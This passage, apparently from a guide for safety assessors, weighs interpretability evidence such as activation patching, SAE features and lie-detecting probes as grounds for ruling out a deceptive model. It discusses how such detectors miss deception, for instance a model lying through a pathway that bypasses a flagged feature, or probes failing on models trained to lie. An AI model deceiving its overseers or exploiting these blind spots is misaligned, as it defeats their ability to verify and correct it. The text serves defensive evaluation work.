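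Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input. The first unit copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, but the output would include twice its value if it changed. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

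The experimenter now patches from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal direction between the first and second units. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first unit. The patch spreads that difference over both units, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The real pathway runs through the third unit, which the patch left unchanged. The patch combined a unit that doesn't affect the output with one that is otherwise never active, yet the output is the same as if the experimenter had patched the place where the network keeps its input.

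They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as the one about Mary and John, where the model must avoid repeating "John". They searched automatically for the direction that best switches the model's answer to the wrong name. They ran the search in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs that later layers read. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and a negative value means it grew.

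| What they patched | Unimportant layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole layer or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

In the unimportant layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no route to the output, like the first unit in the small network. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model get the answer right. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so this kind of search can find a direction with a strong effect even in a layer that has learned nothing. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks.

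Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later parts of the network ignore, so a good direction can contain a disconnected part. They calculate that in the small network, even the third unit, the real pathway, keeps only 20% of its effect when its disconnected part is removed.

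The 20% figure holds only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its shorter length. Patching along a subspace means rescaling that part to full length, and then the third unit keeps its whole effect. The misleading diagonal direction also keeps its whole effect, because both directions leave the same remainder in a network with a single output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, though not for quite the reason they give.

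Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is too small. The 46.7% patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A model can lose about half of its preference for an answer without changing its behaviour, for example when its confidence falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one part of a network rarely decides an answer alone, and that three parts with this effect would change it. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall, because the search learned from a single pair of facts and could easily have overfitted.

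The two teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues ran the search, it switched the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the other layer. Both teams would tell an assessor to trust only the first result. For the deception feature, the assessor should ask how often the patch changes the answer, whether the effect remains without the disconnected part, and whether it appears with random weights. If the company's direction resembles the diagonal one, a model could lie through another pathway while the feature stayed inactive.

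### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Another problem remains even if every test is sound. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They wanted to know which method the network had learned, and where in the network it was computed.

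Researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations in which every unit's activations matched a logical step. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started with two methods the network might be using and looked for places where patching showed a perfect match. They found 159 such places in total, including some for each method.

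Larger networks made this worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models do many tasks, so the problem could be milder in them, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who believes this has to show it.

They also present the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be the only one if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, can use either of two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. The reply works for XOR, where the researchers can test every combination of inputs. It works less well for a language model, because the tests cover a tiny share of its possible inputs, and two explanations that give the same predictions on the tested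 inputs may give different ones on the rest.

The deception feature could easily have two such explanations. It might be active when the model says something it believes to be false, or when the text tells someone to lie. Both would fit the known cases perfectly if those were all instructed lies. But they make opposite predictions about a model that lies without instructions, which is the case the company needs to rule out. So the assessor should ask what else the feature could represent and test it on inputs where the explanations predict different results.

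### Can interpretability carry a safety case?

Researchers disagree about whether better methods will eventually support the company's argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most hopeful. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A scan that found most serious faults, with known error rates, would be a basis for assurance, but the prospect of one does not strengthen the evidence that a feature provides today.

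Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability may never succeed. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone can reduce the behaviour of a modern model, with its terabytes of weights, to a paragraph, because if someone could, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. Any short explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

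Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing individual mechanisms.

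*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a reply to the compression argument. A network that handles new inputs well must have learned some regularity in its training data, and a shorter description can capture that regularity. People might not be able to understand that description, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that they can "Explanatory Optimism", and acknowledge that it is a conjecture without which the field's project would be intractable. They also accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, so their reply does not resolve the objection about rare cases.

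Assessors face the same problem with representation engineering. The probes in *Did you lie?* read patterns across many neurons, and they did badly on models trained to lie. Whatever the method, someone still has to measure how often it misses actual deception.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of two of the papers above, took a position between these two in 2025, arguing that interpretability should be one imperfect layer of protection among several. Barez and colleagues similarly describe it as one methodology among many, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks. Several layers help less if they fail on the same models. In another invented example, three methods each miss 40% of deceptive models and raise false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Three negative results lower a 10% chance of deception to about 0.7% if the methods' errors are independent, but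 only to about 4% if all three miss the same models.

A probe, an SAE feature and a patching experiment on the same activations could all fail for the same reason. Monitoring a model's behavior after release is more likely to fail on different models than these methods do, so it may add more than a second interpretability method would.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation should be causal and falsifiable, and that its steps should match the model's own intermediate steps, not just produce the same outputs. The company's claim falls short because "a feature linked to deception" doesn't specify how the model comes to deceive or what observation would prove the link wrong. Even matching the intermediate steps doesn't single out one explanation, since hundreds of interpretations matched those steps for each circuit in the XOR network.

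### How strong must the evidence be?

Which interpretability evidence should count depends on what the assessor wants to use it for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. For a deployment decision, it helps to separate confirming a fault from ruling one out.

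| Use | What the evidence needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting where to look | Leads that turn out right more often than chance | Wasted time |
| Confirming a fault found in another way | A low false-alarm rate and a causal test that survives the checks above | Developers blame or repair the wrong thing |
| Ruling a fault out | A low miss rate on held-out cases that resemble real use, a null baseline, a causal test and an independent rerun | A dangerous model goes on sale |

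A weak label can be good enough for the first use. When SAE features pointed AuditBench's agent towards one model's hostility to AI regulation, the agent could question the model about the subject, so nobody had to trust the labels. Even then, the assessor should compare the method with simpler ones, such as the text-only tools that did better in that case.

The same feature can be strong evidence for one purpose and weak for another. Suppose testers catch the invented company's model in what looks like a lie, and the assessor now thinks there is a 50% chance that it deceives. If the feature is active, misses 40% of deceptive models and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance rises to

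$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.01}=98\%$$

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would rise only to 86%. To confirm a fault, the company has to prove that the false-alarm rate is low. This is the easier rate to measure because honest responses are much easier to collect than strategic lies.

The company in the example wants to rule out a fault, but its evidence is an inactive feature with an unknown miss rate. The assessor should leave the 10% unchanged and base the decision on the other evidence. They can still ask the company to keep monitoring the feature after release and to state in advance what it will do if the feature becomes active.
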